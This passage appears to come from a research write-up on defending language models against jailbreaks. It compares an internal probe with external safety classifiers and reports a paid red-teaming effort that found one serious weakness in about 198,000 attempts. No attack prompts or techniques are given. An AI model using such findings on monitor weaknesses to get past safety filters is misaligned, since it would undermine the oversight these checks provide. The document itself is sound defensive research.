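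Combining the probe with an external classifier worked better than combining two external classifiers. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with the external classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores were with each other. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a second check helps most when its errors differ from the first's. The probe's errors may differ because the hidden states supply different information from the text, or just because the probe used a different and probably larger model than the external classifiers did.

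The probe learned from labelled examples of harmful exchanges, so its success doesn't show that measuring distance from normal text would work as well. Chen and colleagues tested FreqMask-KM and other unsupervised methods, and all of them performed worse than a probe.

Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the attackers found one serious weakness, or 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the earlier design. With only one discovery, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, so the improvement is uncertain. Still, this is a harder test than the published attacks that Tehabsim and colleagues used, because attackers can adapt to any filter, including one based on a surface or internal score.
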